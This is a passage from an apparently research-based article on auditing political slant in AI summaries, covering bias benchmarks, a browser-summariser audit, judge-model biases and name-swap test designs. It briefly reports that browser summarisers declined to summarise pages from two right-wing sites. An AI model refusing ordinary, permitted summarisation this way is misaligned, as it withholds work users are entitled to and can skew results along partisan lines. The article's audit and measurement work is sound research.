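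The scores depend partly on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader instead of Claude. Their grades differed most for Llama 4, and GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the prompt asked. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic also acknowledged there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

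### Results from June 2026

The Washington Post tested newer models in an investigation that Wulfsohn (2026) covered on 26 June in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of each model's answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
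|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers and Claude in 57%. Gab, a right-wing social media platform, says it built its Arya model on conservative principles, but Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but gave even more left-leaning ones.

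The Post's measure comes close to measuring omission, because it counts answers that leave out one side's arguments entirely. The Decoder objects that sorting answers into left and right may be too simple, since some right-leaning positions on the tested topics conflict with scientific consensus. This objection, like the one about false balance, matters less for summaries of debates.

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Grok 4 was near the top of Anthropic's ranking, but Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers to the Post. In the Stanford study, people rated DeepSeek's models as neutral on average, while the Post found DeepSeek V4 Pro to be the second most one-sided of six models. The tests used different model versions, but they also set different tasks. A model may argue either case equally well on request and still give only one side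 when a user asks an open question.

### Why an opinion need not shape a summary

A model that usually argues for rent caps could still report the case against them accurately when it summarizes a hearing. If someone just asks the model whether the town should cap rents, the question doesn't mention developers or repair costs, so whether the answer does depends on what the model learned in training. If the prompt instead contains the whole transcript of the hearing, it includes all twelve of the opponents' arguments, and each makes a matching sentence in the summary more likely.

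A preference could still affect which eight arguments the summary includes. The model might rank arguments that resemble its usual answers as more important, or its preference might matter only when two arguments seem equally important. In the second case, if only one of the eight arguments is chosen from a tie, the preference can change at most that one argument, however one-sided the model's opinions are.

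A model's summaries could even slant against its usual leanings. Training against political bias might make a model tone down statements that resemble opinions it usually expresses, or give extra space to the side it usually neglects. So researchers have to measure the direction of slant in the summaries themselves and can't infer it from the model's answers.

### Ordinary summaries compared with partisan ones

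In *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) tested whether a model's ordinary summaries resemble one party's version of the news. They collected 20,344 articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models, all now long out of date, summarised each article three times, once without political instructions, once from a pro-Democratic viewpoint and once from a pro-Republican one.

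The researchers then trained one classifier to tell the ordinary summaries from the Democratic ones, and another to tell them from the Republican ones. The more often a classifier is right, the more the two kinds of summary differ. Their index is

P = accuracy (ordinary vs Democratic) − accuracy (ordinary vs Republican)

A negative value means the ordinary summaries are closer to the Democratic versions. The average was −2.8 percentage points. LLaMA-7B had the strongest lean overall, at −4.9, while Vicuna-7B was almost exactly neutral. The strongest lean on any single topic was −9.5, for Google's PaLM 2 on guns.

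These differences are small, and the classifiers did little better than guessing. When Vijay and colleagues tested the classifiers on summaries from the same model that wrote their training summaries, they were right about 55% of the time for Democratic versions and 58% for Republican ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

The articles could also have produced the result. A faithful summary of a left-leaning article should resemble the Democratic version more closely, and the index does not adjust for the article's own slant. An auditor could avoid this problem by using the same method on debates that give both sides equal speaking time. The index would still not show which arguments the summaries left out.

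### Partisan news in three browsers

A more recent audit by Xia and colleagues compared each summary with its source. In February and March 2026, they used the summarisers built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet to process 13,777 political articles from 15 US outlets, producing 41,331 summaries. GPT-5.2 then rated every article and summary for ideology, from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right), and for its stance towards each party.

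The browsers mostly made the news less partisan. On average, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones got a less biased summary, and 94.7% of neutral articles got a neutral one. When articles took a stance towards a party, however, the browsers treated Republicans differently. The table shows how often articles with each stance got a more neutral summary.

| Stance of the article | Articles | Average | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
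|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours Democrats | 752 | 34.9% | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Criticises Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Favours Republicans | 835 | 41.2% | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Criticises Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% | 24% | 24% | 20% |

All three browsers toned down praise of Republicans significantly more often than criticism of them. They also toned down criticism of Democrats more often than criticism of Republicans.

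Xia and colleagues looked for an explanation by reading 20 articles and their 60 summaries. Praise often lay in tone, emphasis or one-sided quotations, which a summary easily loses. Criticism was more often the substance of an article, so summaries kept it. Xia and colleagues also found that articles critical of Republicans tended to be about that criticism alone, whereas criticism of Democrats was often a secondary theme in articles that praised Republicans. GPT-5.2 labelled 27% of the anti-Democratic articles as also pro-Republican, and 14% of the anti-Republican articles as also pro-Democratic.

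The browsers toned down praise of Democrats at almost the same rate as criticism of them, so the idea that praise is easier to lose than criticism can't be the whole explanation. The difference in how the articles mixed their themes is a more helpful explanation, because it would make criticism of Democrats easier to drop.

Edge may also have a bias of its own. It toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while the other two browsers showed no significant difference. Edge usually introduces its summaries as "clear, concise", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. The cause could be the model, Microsoft's instructions to it or some other part of the product.

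The percentages can mislead about the overall effect because the sample contained five times as many articles criticising Republicans as favouring them. On average, the browsers toned down criticism of Republicans in about 950 articles and praise of them in about 340. One way to measure the overall balance is to score each text for each party (1 if it favours the party, −1 if it criticises it and 0 if it does neither), then subtract the Republicans' average from the Democrats'. The audit's published counts give these results.

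| Measure | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' advantage in stance | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Average ideology (negative = left) | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The summaries as a whole favoured Democrats about as much as the articles did, and only Edge moved the average ideology to the left, by about 0.04. The browsers had almost no partisan slant relative to the balance of the original articles, but they were slanted against Republicans if the baseline is equal treatment of articles with equally strong stances.

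The averages also hide opposite shifts on different topics. On gender and diversity policies, 14% of neutral articles got left-leaning summaries and 3% got right-leaning ones. On immigration, the figures were 10% and 2%. Summaries of articles on guns, religion, the economy and the Middle East shifted to the right, with the browsers toning down left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones. An audit of a parliament's summaries should therefore report results by topic, because an opposite slant on guns doesn't correct the summaries of a committee that deals only with immigration.

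### What the browser audit couldn't measure

The audit's accuracy score is the share of a summary's sentences that GPT-5.5 judged to be supported by the article, so a missing argument can't lower it. The score averaged 82.8%, with almost no difference between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

Xia and colleagues examined 159 articles that were neutral in sentiment but got negative summaries from all three browsers. These summaries generally emphasised the criticism and left out much of the context that softened it. Counting whose defence was left out would have been much closer to a test of political slant.

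The researchers also dropped two right-wing sites, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. On Breitbart pages, Comet displayed a message attributing the refusal to the user's or organisation's settings. Averages over completed summaries leave out these refusals, whatever the reason for them, so an auditor should count refusals separately for each side.

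### FairNews: five measures of fairness

Summarising several articles at once gives a model more opportunity to favour one side, because it must choose between sources as well as within them. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang and colleagues built a dataset called FairNews from groups of articles on the same event, each with left, centre and right sources. They gave 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families up to 5,000 words per event and scored the summaries in five ways:

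- *Neutralisation* is the share of sentences with neutral sentiment.
- *Equal Fairness* is the gap between the largest and smallest shares of left, centre and right content.
- *Ratio Fairness* is the distance between the political mix of the articles and that of the summary.
- *Entity Coverage* is the share of named people, organisations and other entities that the summary keeps.
- *Entity Sentiment Similarity* compares the sentiment towards the most frequent entities in the articles and the summary.

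Equal Fairness and Ratio Fairness use different baselines, so they conflict whenever the sources are uneven.

Medium-sized models often did best overall. The fairest version in each family had 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for Gemma 3, 8 billion for Llama 3 and 7 billion for Qwen 2.5. The largest versions had 27, 70 and 72 billion, respectively. Huang and colleagues apply this finding only to comparisons between models in the same family. They tested no commercial models, so a council can't assume that a smaller version of the product it uses would be fairer.

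Entity Coverage is the only one of the five measures that directly checks whether a summary leaves out something from the source, but neither it nor Equal Fairness identifies which side is underrepresented. FairNews can therefore show that a model's summaries are uneven, but not that they lean left.

### PoliFrameQA: which side's facts get into the answer?

Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, came closer to measuring selection by following individual facts from source to answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds documents and then uses them to write an answer. Their PoliFrameQA benchmark pairs each of 1,907 questions with a left, a centre and a right article about the same issue. The model is given all three, so the researchers know which evidence it had.

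GPT-4o-mini first answered each question from one article at a time. Software then split these answers into about 71,400 atomic facts. More than one side reported roughly 47,000 of them. Only one side reported the rest, which the software sorted into 19,200 neutral facts and 5,200 that might sway readers. The researchers call these 5,200 facts biased, though they may be true. People agreed only moderately about which facts belonged in this group (kappa 0.46).

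The researchers then scored the answer that each model wrote from all three articles:

Coverage = shared and neutral facts in the answer / all shared and neutral facts

BiasRatio = biased facts in the answer / all facts in the answer

SBias for one side = that side's biased facts in the answer / all of that side's biased facts

Suppose the articles contain 32 shared and neutral facts, four biased facts from the left and four from the right. An answer includes 16 of the shared and neutral facts, one of the left's biased facts and three of the right's, for a total of 20. Coverage is 50%, BiasRatio is 20%, and SBias is 25% for the left and 75% for the right. The side with the higher SBias, here the right, is the one whose framing the answer repeated more.

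In the main test, four models each repeated a larger share of the right's biased facts than of the centre's, but only by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. Every model's 95% confidence interval included zero, so none of these gaps is statistically significant by itself. The left's share minus the centre's ranged from −1.3 to 4.1 points.

Lai and colleagues also compared eight models, including newer and larger ones, on 500 of the questions. Seven repeated a larger share of the right's biased facts than of the left's, by 3 to 13 points. A left lean would produce the opposite pattern. But each share is uncertain by 5 or 6 points, and the models' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all eight answered the same questions and came from only two families. Larger models in both families repeated more biased facts from every side than smaller ones did.

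An audit of omission would also need a separate Coverage score for each side. PoliFrameQA's main Coverage score combines neutral facts from the left, centre and right. A model could repeat both sides' biased facts equally often and still leave out twice as many neutral facts from the right as from the left. Since the dataset records which side each fact came from, researchers could calculate these scores without new annotations.

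### Remedies that say less

A summary that reads "The council heard arguments for and against a rent cap" is useless, even though it has no partisan wording and repeats no biased facts. Any remedy for slant can fail this way if researchers measure only the remaining bias.

Lai and colleagues found signs that models' political leanings carry over into their summaries when they tried to make answers more balanced. They tested four methods. Two changed the prompt: one explained what left, centre and right reporting looks like, and the other added a brief instruction to be neutral. The other two trained the model further to prefer less biased answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a second model to score answers. The results for Llama 2 follow.

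| Remedy | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias, left | SBias, centre | SBias, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 7.9% | 51.2% | 51.7% | 57.9% |
| Explanation of leanings | 43.7% | 7.0% | 59.0% | 52.6% | 55.2% |
| Neutrality instruction | 43.7% | 6.7% | 58.9% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| RLHF | 40.4% | 6.4% | 57.7% | 66.7% | 62.3% |
| DPO | 22.8% | 2.6% | 57.4% | 62.7% | 60.9% |

DPO cut BiasRatio by two thirds but also halved Coverage, and the share of biased facts that summaries repeated from each side did not fall. Results for Qwen 2 were similar. Lai and colleagues conclude that the remedies reduced bias mainly by making models include fewer facts.

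The figures don't fully fit that explanation. If an answer became shorter but repeated as many biased facts, those facts would make up more of it, so its BiasRatio would rise. Either large differences between questions are lost in the averages, or the answers shrank less than the Coverage scores suggest. Coverage can also fall when a model rewords facts so freely that the software no longer detects them, which Lai and colleagues think happened with some newer models. Reporting answer lengths alongside these scores would help distinguish shorter answers from reworded ones.

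The loss of content is clear either way, and FairNews adds to the evidence, since prompts meant to make summaries fairer lowered Entity Coverage in all three model families. An auditor testing a remedy on parliamentary debates should therefore keep the summary's length constant and report how many of each side's arguments it conveys with and without the remedy. If opponents went from four arguments to two and supporters from six to two, the summary would be more equal but would leave out more of both sides' arguments.

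### Does leaning predict omission?

None of these studies measured both opinions and omissions in the same models, and results from separate studies match poorly. OpenAI's models had the strongest left lean in both the Stanford study and the Post's test, yet GPT-5 showed no clear party gap in the European Parliament summaries, while two Claude models conveyed left-of-centre groups better. Google's models were the most balanced in both tests of leaning, but Chrome's summariser, which runs on Gemini, toned down praise of Republicans much more often than criticism of them. The versions and tasks differ, so these mismatches don't rule out a connection, but they are a good reason not to use a model's leaning score to predict slant in its summaries.

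When summaries show a political difference, it more often favours the left, as in the old models' ordinary summaries, the browsers' treatment of praise and criticism, and the party gap in the European Parliament. PoliFrameQA provides weak evidence of the opposite, and a general pull towards the centre could look partisan whenever one side's sources use stronger language. A model's leaning therefore seems at best a weak guide to what it omits. If leaning has an effect, summaries probably omit more from the right than from the left, but nobody has shown this by counting each side's missing arguments.

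A user's request may affect a summary more than the model's usual leaning does. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) report that politically worded requests cut the average neutrality rating of summaries of congressional speeches from 4.24 to 2.14 out of 5. Their table implies that the average under those requests was lower still, at about 1.7.

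Comparing models is an inefficient way to test whether a model's opinions affect what it omits. With only six models, the rank correlation between leaning and omission would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Researchers could instead compare topics within one model. If the model gives only left-leaning arguments about the death penalty but both sides of school vouchers, they could have it summarise balanced debates on each. If its opinions affect what it omits, it should leave out more of the right's arguments in the death penalty debates than in the voucher debates. Repeating this over many topics would also help separate the effect of the model's opinions from a general tendency to omit one party's material.

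## Can the judges of a summary be trusted?

To count each side's missing arguments, a judge has to decide whether the summary conveyed each argument and whether that argument mattered. If those decisions favour one side, an audit can report a slant that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Partisan readers, the people who spoke at the hearing and language models could all act as judges, but none of them is reliable without checks.

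### Partisan readers

People with strong opposing political views often each see the same coverage as biased against their own side, a tendency called the *hostile media effect*. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in Beirut refugee camps. The students rated the programmes from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. Pro-Israeli students' ratings averaged 2.9 and pro-Arab students' ratings averaged 6.7.

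The two groups also disagreed about what the programmes contained. Pro-Israeli students recalled that 16% of the references to Israel were favourable and 57% unfavourable, while pro-Arab students put the figures at 42% and 26%. The groups still disagreed about fairness after the researchers adjusted for these differences in recall. Each side apparently believed that most of the evidence supported its own position, so even an account it saw as balanced would seem too kind to the other side. An auditor can reduce the memory problem by giving readers the text and asking about one argument at a time, but readers may still disagree about which arguments mattered.

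The mix of readers can determine the result. The study had 68 pro-Israeli students and 27 pro-Arab ones. Averaging the two groups' ratings with equal weight gives 4.8, which is close to fair, but averaging all 95 students' ratings gives 4.0, which suggests a bias against Israel. Neither average measures how fair the programmes were. The 49 neutral students averaged 3.8, but the more knowledgeable among them gave ratings about midway between those of the two partisan groups.

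The effect doesn't always appear. In earlier pilot studies with supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, Vallone and colleagues found no general tendency to see hostile bias, perhaps because few participants felt strongly about either man. Scores of later experiments and surveys have found the effect in other settings, according to a review by Perloff.

Believing that AI wrote a text can also change how biased it seems. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* describes two experiments in which 1,197 Americans read an article about gun regulation. People who thought AI had written it saw less hostility, unless they already had a positive attitude towards AI. This is another reason not to tell judges who or what wrote a summary. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, readers also saw more bias in balanced articles when the wording was highly emotional. A general fairness rating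 therefore can't show whether a reader objected to an omission or to the tone.

### The people who spoke

A landlord who testified at a rent-cap hearing knows whether the phrase "concerns about supply" in a summary adequately describes their testimony, while other judges have to work that out from the transcript. But the landlord may also think that every point they made belonged in the summary.

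The Beirut study offers some indirect evidence for this worry. In both partisan groups, students who considered themselves more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side. Vallone and colleagues suggest that such people can think of more facts that the coverage should have included. A witness who spent a week preparing ten arguments is in a similar position. DeliberationBank's raters judged how well the summaries conveyed their own opinions, so the judge model trained on their ratings may have learned the same tendency.

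Auditors can use speakers' knowledge without letting the speakers set the standard. Before seeing the summary, each speaker could divide 100 points among their arguments according to importance. This would prevent speakers from calling every argument essential, or from deciding that an argument was important only after finding it missing. After seeing the summary, they would judge only whether it conveys each argument accurately.

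### Language models as judges

A judge model can check every argument in thousands of summaries, but a party's name may change how it reads a statement. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave four models 200 immigration statements from Austrian election manifestos. The models labelled each statement positive, negative or neutral, once without a party name and once with each of four party names. Adding the Greens' name made a positive label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and adding the far-right Freedom Party's name made a negative label 17.2 points more likely. Telling the models to ignore party names did not solve the problem.

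In the original version of this experiment, human coders reacted only to the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party, but the models also reacted to those of the two centrist parties. The 2024 preprint *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* uses the same statistical method to compare the size of the effect in people and models. The Greens' name made a positive label 22 points more likely from people and 46 points more likely from models. These models are now old, but auditors can easily guard against the problem by removing party names from the transcript and the summary before giving them to the judge.

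Removing names won't help if a model misreads how one side argues. *ParlAI Vote* (2025) examined models that predicted European Parliament members' votes from their speeches. When right-wing members criticised a proposal, the models often treated the criticism as a call for improvements and wrongly predicted a vote in favour. However, *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more accurate predictions for far-right groups than for far-left ones. An auditor therefore can't assume which side a judge will misread.

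Some models also understate opposition. In a set of tweets about abortion, 67.5% expressed opposition according to the reference labels, but the three models tested in *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found opposition in only 27.9% to 43.9%. They labelled many of the opposing tweets neutral. A judge with this tendency might accept "she raised concerns" as an adequate summary of "I will vote against this bill".

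A clear definition may not be enough to prevent such errors. If an auditor tells a judge to count an argument as "conveyed" only when the summary includes the reason for it, the judge might still apply the everyday meaning and accept a bare mention. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by swapping the definitions of labels, as if "rally" had the definition of "march" and vice versa. On news reports of American protests, the small model Mistral-7B gave the label that matched the new definition 10.8% of the time and kept to the original label 55.8% of the time. On party manifestos, the figures were 3.2% and 30.3%. Training two small models on human-labelled examples made both keep to the original labels more often. A simpler test for an auditor is to drop the requirement for a reason and check whether the judge then counts more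 arguments as conveyed.

### Judges that prefer their own kind

Judge models also tend to favour text from models like themselves. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) choose between pairs of answers. No model judged its own answers, but each family's judge favoured answers from its own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed a similar bias on one benchmark in *CyclicJudge* (2026), where it was harsher than the average judge on every model's answers except its own.

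Awuni and colleagues measured judges' bias toward their own model family by comparing different judges' ratings of the same family's answers. The more obvious method, comparing a judge's ratings of its own family with its ratings of others, misleadingly made Qwen look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. The first method found a bias of 7.6 points in both. The same mistake is possible when measuring political slant. If a judge gives higher ratings to coverage of the left, the judge may be biased, or the summaries may really cover the left better.

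A judge's preference for a model family matters most when an auditor compares summarisers. It matters less when the auditor compares how one summariser treats different parties, because the same model wrote about both. But Awuni and colleagues found that much of the preference was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge. A judge might therefore also favour a party whose language is more predictable to it, though the study didn't test this.

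### Which automatic scores work?

*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) tested automatic scores on political summaries with known coverage. Annotators marked the most important passages in left-leaning and right-leaning texts, and a model rewrote each passage as a key point. The researchers then built 370 summaries that included some of these points and left out others. They also added errors, such as a point with its meaning reversed or one taken from the other side.

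Coverage was the share of the source's key points that a summary included. Faithfulness was the share of the summary's points that matched the source. A summary with three of a source's five key points, plus one reversed point, would have 60% coverage and 75% faithfulness. The table shows how well four scores measured coverage.

| Score | Correlation with true coverage | Picked the fuller of two summaries |
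|---|---|---|
| Judge model, rating from 1 to 5 | 0.71 | 74% |
| BERTScore (recall) | 0.53 | 82% |
| ROUGE-L (recall) | 0.47 | 78% |
| BLEURT | 0.09 | 53% |

Ri and colleagues conclude that judge models work better than traditional scores such as ROUGE and BERTScore. The judge models did have higher correlations, but BERTScore was better at choosing between two summaries of the same source. The judge's five-point scale may have produced many ties. For faithfulness, a judge model again had the highest correlation (0.71) but picked the more faithful summary only 54% of the time. AlignScore, which checks factual consistency, had a correlation of 0.65 and picked correctly 77% of the time.

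The annotators agreed more about what a summary contained than about what mattered in the source. The overlap between two people's choices was 92% for points in summaries, compared with 65% for random choices, and 67% for key points in source texts, compared with 24% for random choices. This check covered only five documents, but it supports treating whether a summary conveyed a point and whether that point mattered as separate questions.

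The researchers also used the scores to improve summaries. A small Llama model wrote nine versions of each summary, and a Qwen model rated them so that the system could keep the best one. This method is called *reranking*. Human annotators then counted the key points.

| Method | Key points included | Key points omitted |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Best of nine | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Further training on reranked summaries | 1.7 | 2.5 |

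Reranking helped, but even the best method left out more than half of the key points. Each summary covered only one side's views, and the main results combine left and right, so they don't show whether the scores worked equally well for both. If they didn't, reranking could add a slant. For example, a judge that recognises the left's arguments more easily will tend to choose the versions that contain more of them.

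### How an unequal judge creates a false slant

Suppose a summariser conveys exactly half of each side's arguments, and the judge recognises 95% of the left-wing arguments in the summaries but only 85% of the right-wing ones. The judge will report coverage of 47.5% for the left (0.50 × 0.95) and 42.5% for the right (0.50 × 0.85). The audit will then show a gap of five percentage points that is due entirely to the judge.

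An auditor who knows the two recognition rates can correct for them by dividing 47.5% by 0.95 and 42.5% by 0.85, which gives 50% for both sides.

Real judges also make the opposite error and count some missing arguments as included. If c is the true coverage, t the recognition rate and f the rate of these false positives, the judge will report

r = ct + (1 − c)f

and solving for the true coverage gives

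c = (r − f) / (t − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models. Suppose the judge in the example also counts 10% of each side's missing arguments as included.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| True coverage | 50% | 50% |
| Coverage the judge reports | 52.5% | 47.5% |
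| Corrected with each side's own error rates | 50% | 50% |
| Corrected with average error rates | 53.1% | 46.9% |

The last row uses the average recognition rate, 90%, for both sides, which widens the false gap to just over six points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. Applying the same correction to both models produced a confident result in favour of the wrong one. An auditor should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each party.

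No formula can correct for a very poor judge. When t is only slightly higher than f, the correction divides by a number close to zero, so small mistakes in the measured error rates become large mistakes in the result. A judge that reports no omissions is also uninformative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that when an automated judge of customer transactions reports no failures, only independent evidence, such as human checks, can show how many it missed.

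### Testing a judge with planted deletions

The auditor can measure these error rates by deleting known arguments from finished summaries:

1. People from both sides confirm which arguments each summary conveys. The auditor picks left-wing and right-wing arguments of similar length, importance and position.
2. The auditor makes copies of the summaries with some of these arguments deleted, taking equal numbers from each side. Someone checks that no other sentence still conveys a deleted argument.
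3. The judge gets a list of arguments and one version of a summary, without knowing whether it is an edited copy, and marks each argument as conveyed or missing.
4. For each side, the share of intact arguments marked "conveyed" is the recognition rate, and the share of deleted arguments marked "conveyed" is the false-positive rate.

If either error rate differs between the sides, the auditor can correct for the difference or choose another judge. Comparing only the overall error rates is not enough, because a judge could wrongly mark more of the left's intact arguments as missing and overlook more of the right's deletions, yet make the same total number of mistakes on each side.

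The test needs to be fairly large. With 100 intact and 100 deleted arguments per side, and error rates like those in the example, uncertainty about the judge would give the corrected gap between the sides a margin of error of about seven points either way. With 1,000 of each, the margin would be a little over two points. Software can make the deletions easily, so most of the work is having people confirm what the original summaries convey.

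Clean deletions are probably easier to detect than many real omissions, so in some copies the auditor should replace "the cap will stop new building" with "there were concerns about supply" instead of deleting it, and check whether the judge treats the two sides' weakened arguments alike. Error rates measured on one kind of text may not apply to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's accuracy at matching similar comments on scientific papers, but had to assume that the same error rates applied when people had written both comments. A judge tested on housing debates would need to be tested again before an auditor used it on immigration debates.

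### Panels of judges

Some studies of political bias check their judges more thoroughly than others. Panchagnula and colleagues used a single model to score the coverage and neutrality of summaries of congressional speeches, and left evaluation by human experts to future work. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about international conflicts, used Claude Opus 4.5 as its main judge and tested no other Anthropic models. The researchers repeated the scoring with a judge from another developer, hid the countries' names and compared the scores with human ratings. The two judges ranked the models consistently.

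Agreement between judges is reassuring only if they don't share a bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used models from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as judges, chosen for their different political leanings. The three agreed closely (kappa 0.84–0.91). On a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning, they gave a left-wing text an average of 50, a right-wing text −62 and a supposedly balanced text 16. Either the balanced text leaned left or the judges shared a bias, and adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't show which. Planted deletions can reveal a shared error because the auditor already knows the correct answers.

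A human panel should have equal numbers of people from each party. Ditto et al. (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, combined many experiments and found almost the same average partisan bias in liberals (a correlation of 0.235) and conservatives (0.255). This supports balanced panels, but the two biases may not cancel out on every topic. Language models playing partisans are a poor substitute for human judges. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), models overestimated how favorably readers from the other party would respond to the news they had rewritten.

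If supporters and opponents of the rent cap on a human panel both find that the summaries leave out more of the opponents' arguments, the judges' partisanship is unlikely to explain the result. If each group finds more omissions from its own side, the auditor should re-examine the disputed arguments before reporting any slant.

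## Can slant be audited when there is no correct summary?

An auditor can check that a judge recognises both sides' arguments equally well, but that doesn't settle which arguments a summary should have contained. Although the transcript of the rent-cap hearing shows that opponents made twelve arguments, no document shows which of them belonged in a 300-word summary, and the two sides would probably choose different ones.

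Many findings don't depend on such a list. An auditor can establish that a summary left out a landlord's point about repair costs, or that it conveyed 50% of one side's arguments and 33% of the other's. Calling either result unfair requires a baseline. But people who disagree about how much space the repair costs deserved may still agree that it shouldn't depend on the speaker's party. An auditor can test whether it does by changing the party and having the AI summarise the hearing again.

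Several audit designs work without a correct summary. This is how they would apply to the rent-cap hearing.

| Design | What the auditor does | What a consistent difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Label swap | Exchanges the parties' names | The summariser responds to party names |
| Reordering | Puts the opponents' witnesses first | It responds to speaking order |
| Mirrored debate | Writes equally strong arguments for both sides, then exchanges their form and position | It favours one side's content |
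| Matched insertion | Adds a statement for the cap to one copy and an equivalent one against it to another | It favours one side's content |
| Repeated runs | Summarises the same transcript many times | It regularly drops certain arguments |
| Comparison | Sets the summary beside those by other models or people | It treats the sides differently from the alternatives |

### Swapping politicians' names

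Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, swapped politicians' names in news articles from 2020 and 2021. They used 157,648 articles that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced Trump's name with Biden's and Biden's with Trump's, and also replaced each with Barack Obama's and George W. Bush's. Four summarisers, all now long out of date, then summarised every version.

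Three of the four summarisers wrote their own sentences instead of copying them from the article. When the article was about Trump, these three named him less often than they named whoever replaced him in the text, and they used the word "administration" less. Most of the summarisers associated Biden with the title "Vice President", even in articles from 2021, when he was president. The summaries changed most when the article was mainly about the politician.

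Zhou and Tan did not conclude that the summarisers were slanted against Trump. Their paper gives the direction and statistical significance of each difference but not its size, and with 157,648 articles even a tiny difference can be significant. If a swap changed whether the summary named the politician in a fifth of the articles, a gap of about one percentage point would be enough to pass the paper's strictest threshold (p below 10⁻²⁰).

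Summary length could also account for some of the drop in Trump's rate. The three summarisers tended to write slightly longer summaries about Trump, and Zhou and Tan divided the number of mentions by the length. A single mention gives a rate of 2.0 per 100 words in a 50-word summary, but 1.8 in a 55-word summary.

### Swapping gender in care records

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) ran a more careful swap on a London local authority's records of older people's care needs. Llama 3 corrected the spelling in each record and then rewrote it with the person's gender changed. Rickman removed records that would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and any pair whose sentences no longer matched in number and length, which left 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions at six different length limits.

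Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences. Summaries by Google's Gemma used 4.7% more terms about physical health for men than for women (15,065 versus 14,391) and 8.1% more about mental health. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned "subsequent health complications".

To find out whether Gemma was leaving out women's illnesses or inventing men's, Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original records. The search found only 18 cases across the four models, so the difference came mainly from omission. The two records described the same chest infection, so Rickman did not have to decide how much a good summary would say about it.

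Rickman also tested the scoring software on the original records before using it on the summaries. One of three sentiment classifiers gave different scores to records that differed only in gender, so Rickman dropped it.

The totals for health terms are less certain than they look because the test treated every word as a separate observation, even though each model summarised each version of a record six times. The sentiment analysis did account for several summaries coming from the same record, and it also found a gender difference in Gemma's summaries.

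### Swapping parties

Nobody seems to have published a party swap on summaries of debates. The closest work from 2026 covers other tasks.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found a systematic bias against right-conservative parties using Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) tested how models playing people with different politics respond to Spanish party leaders' posts when the posts are attributed to different names. It also cites research in which naming a news outlet shifted models' ratings of an unchanged article towards the outlet's known leaning.

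These studies make it plausible that party labels affect summaries, but neither they nor the European Parliament study demonstrates it. Cunningham and colleagues left every speaker's real party in place, so the advantage of left-of-centre groups could come from the labels, the speeches or both.

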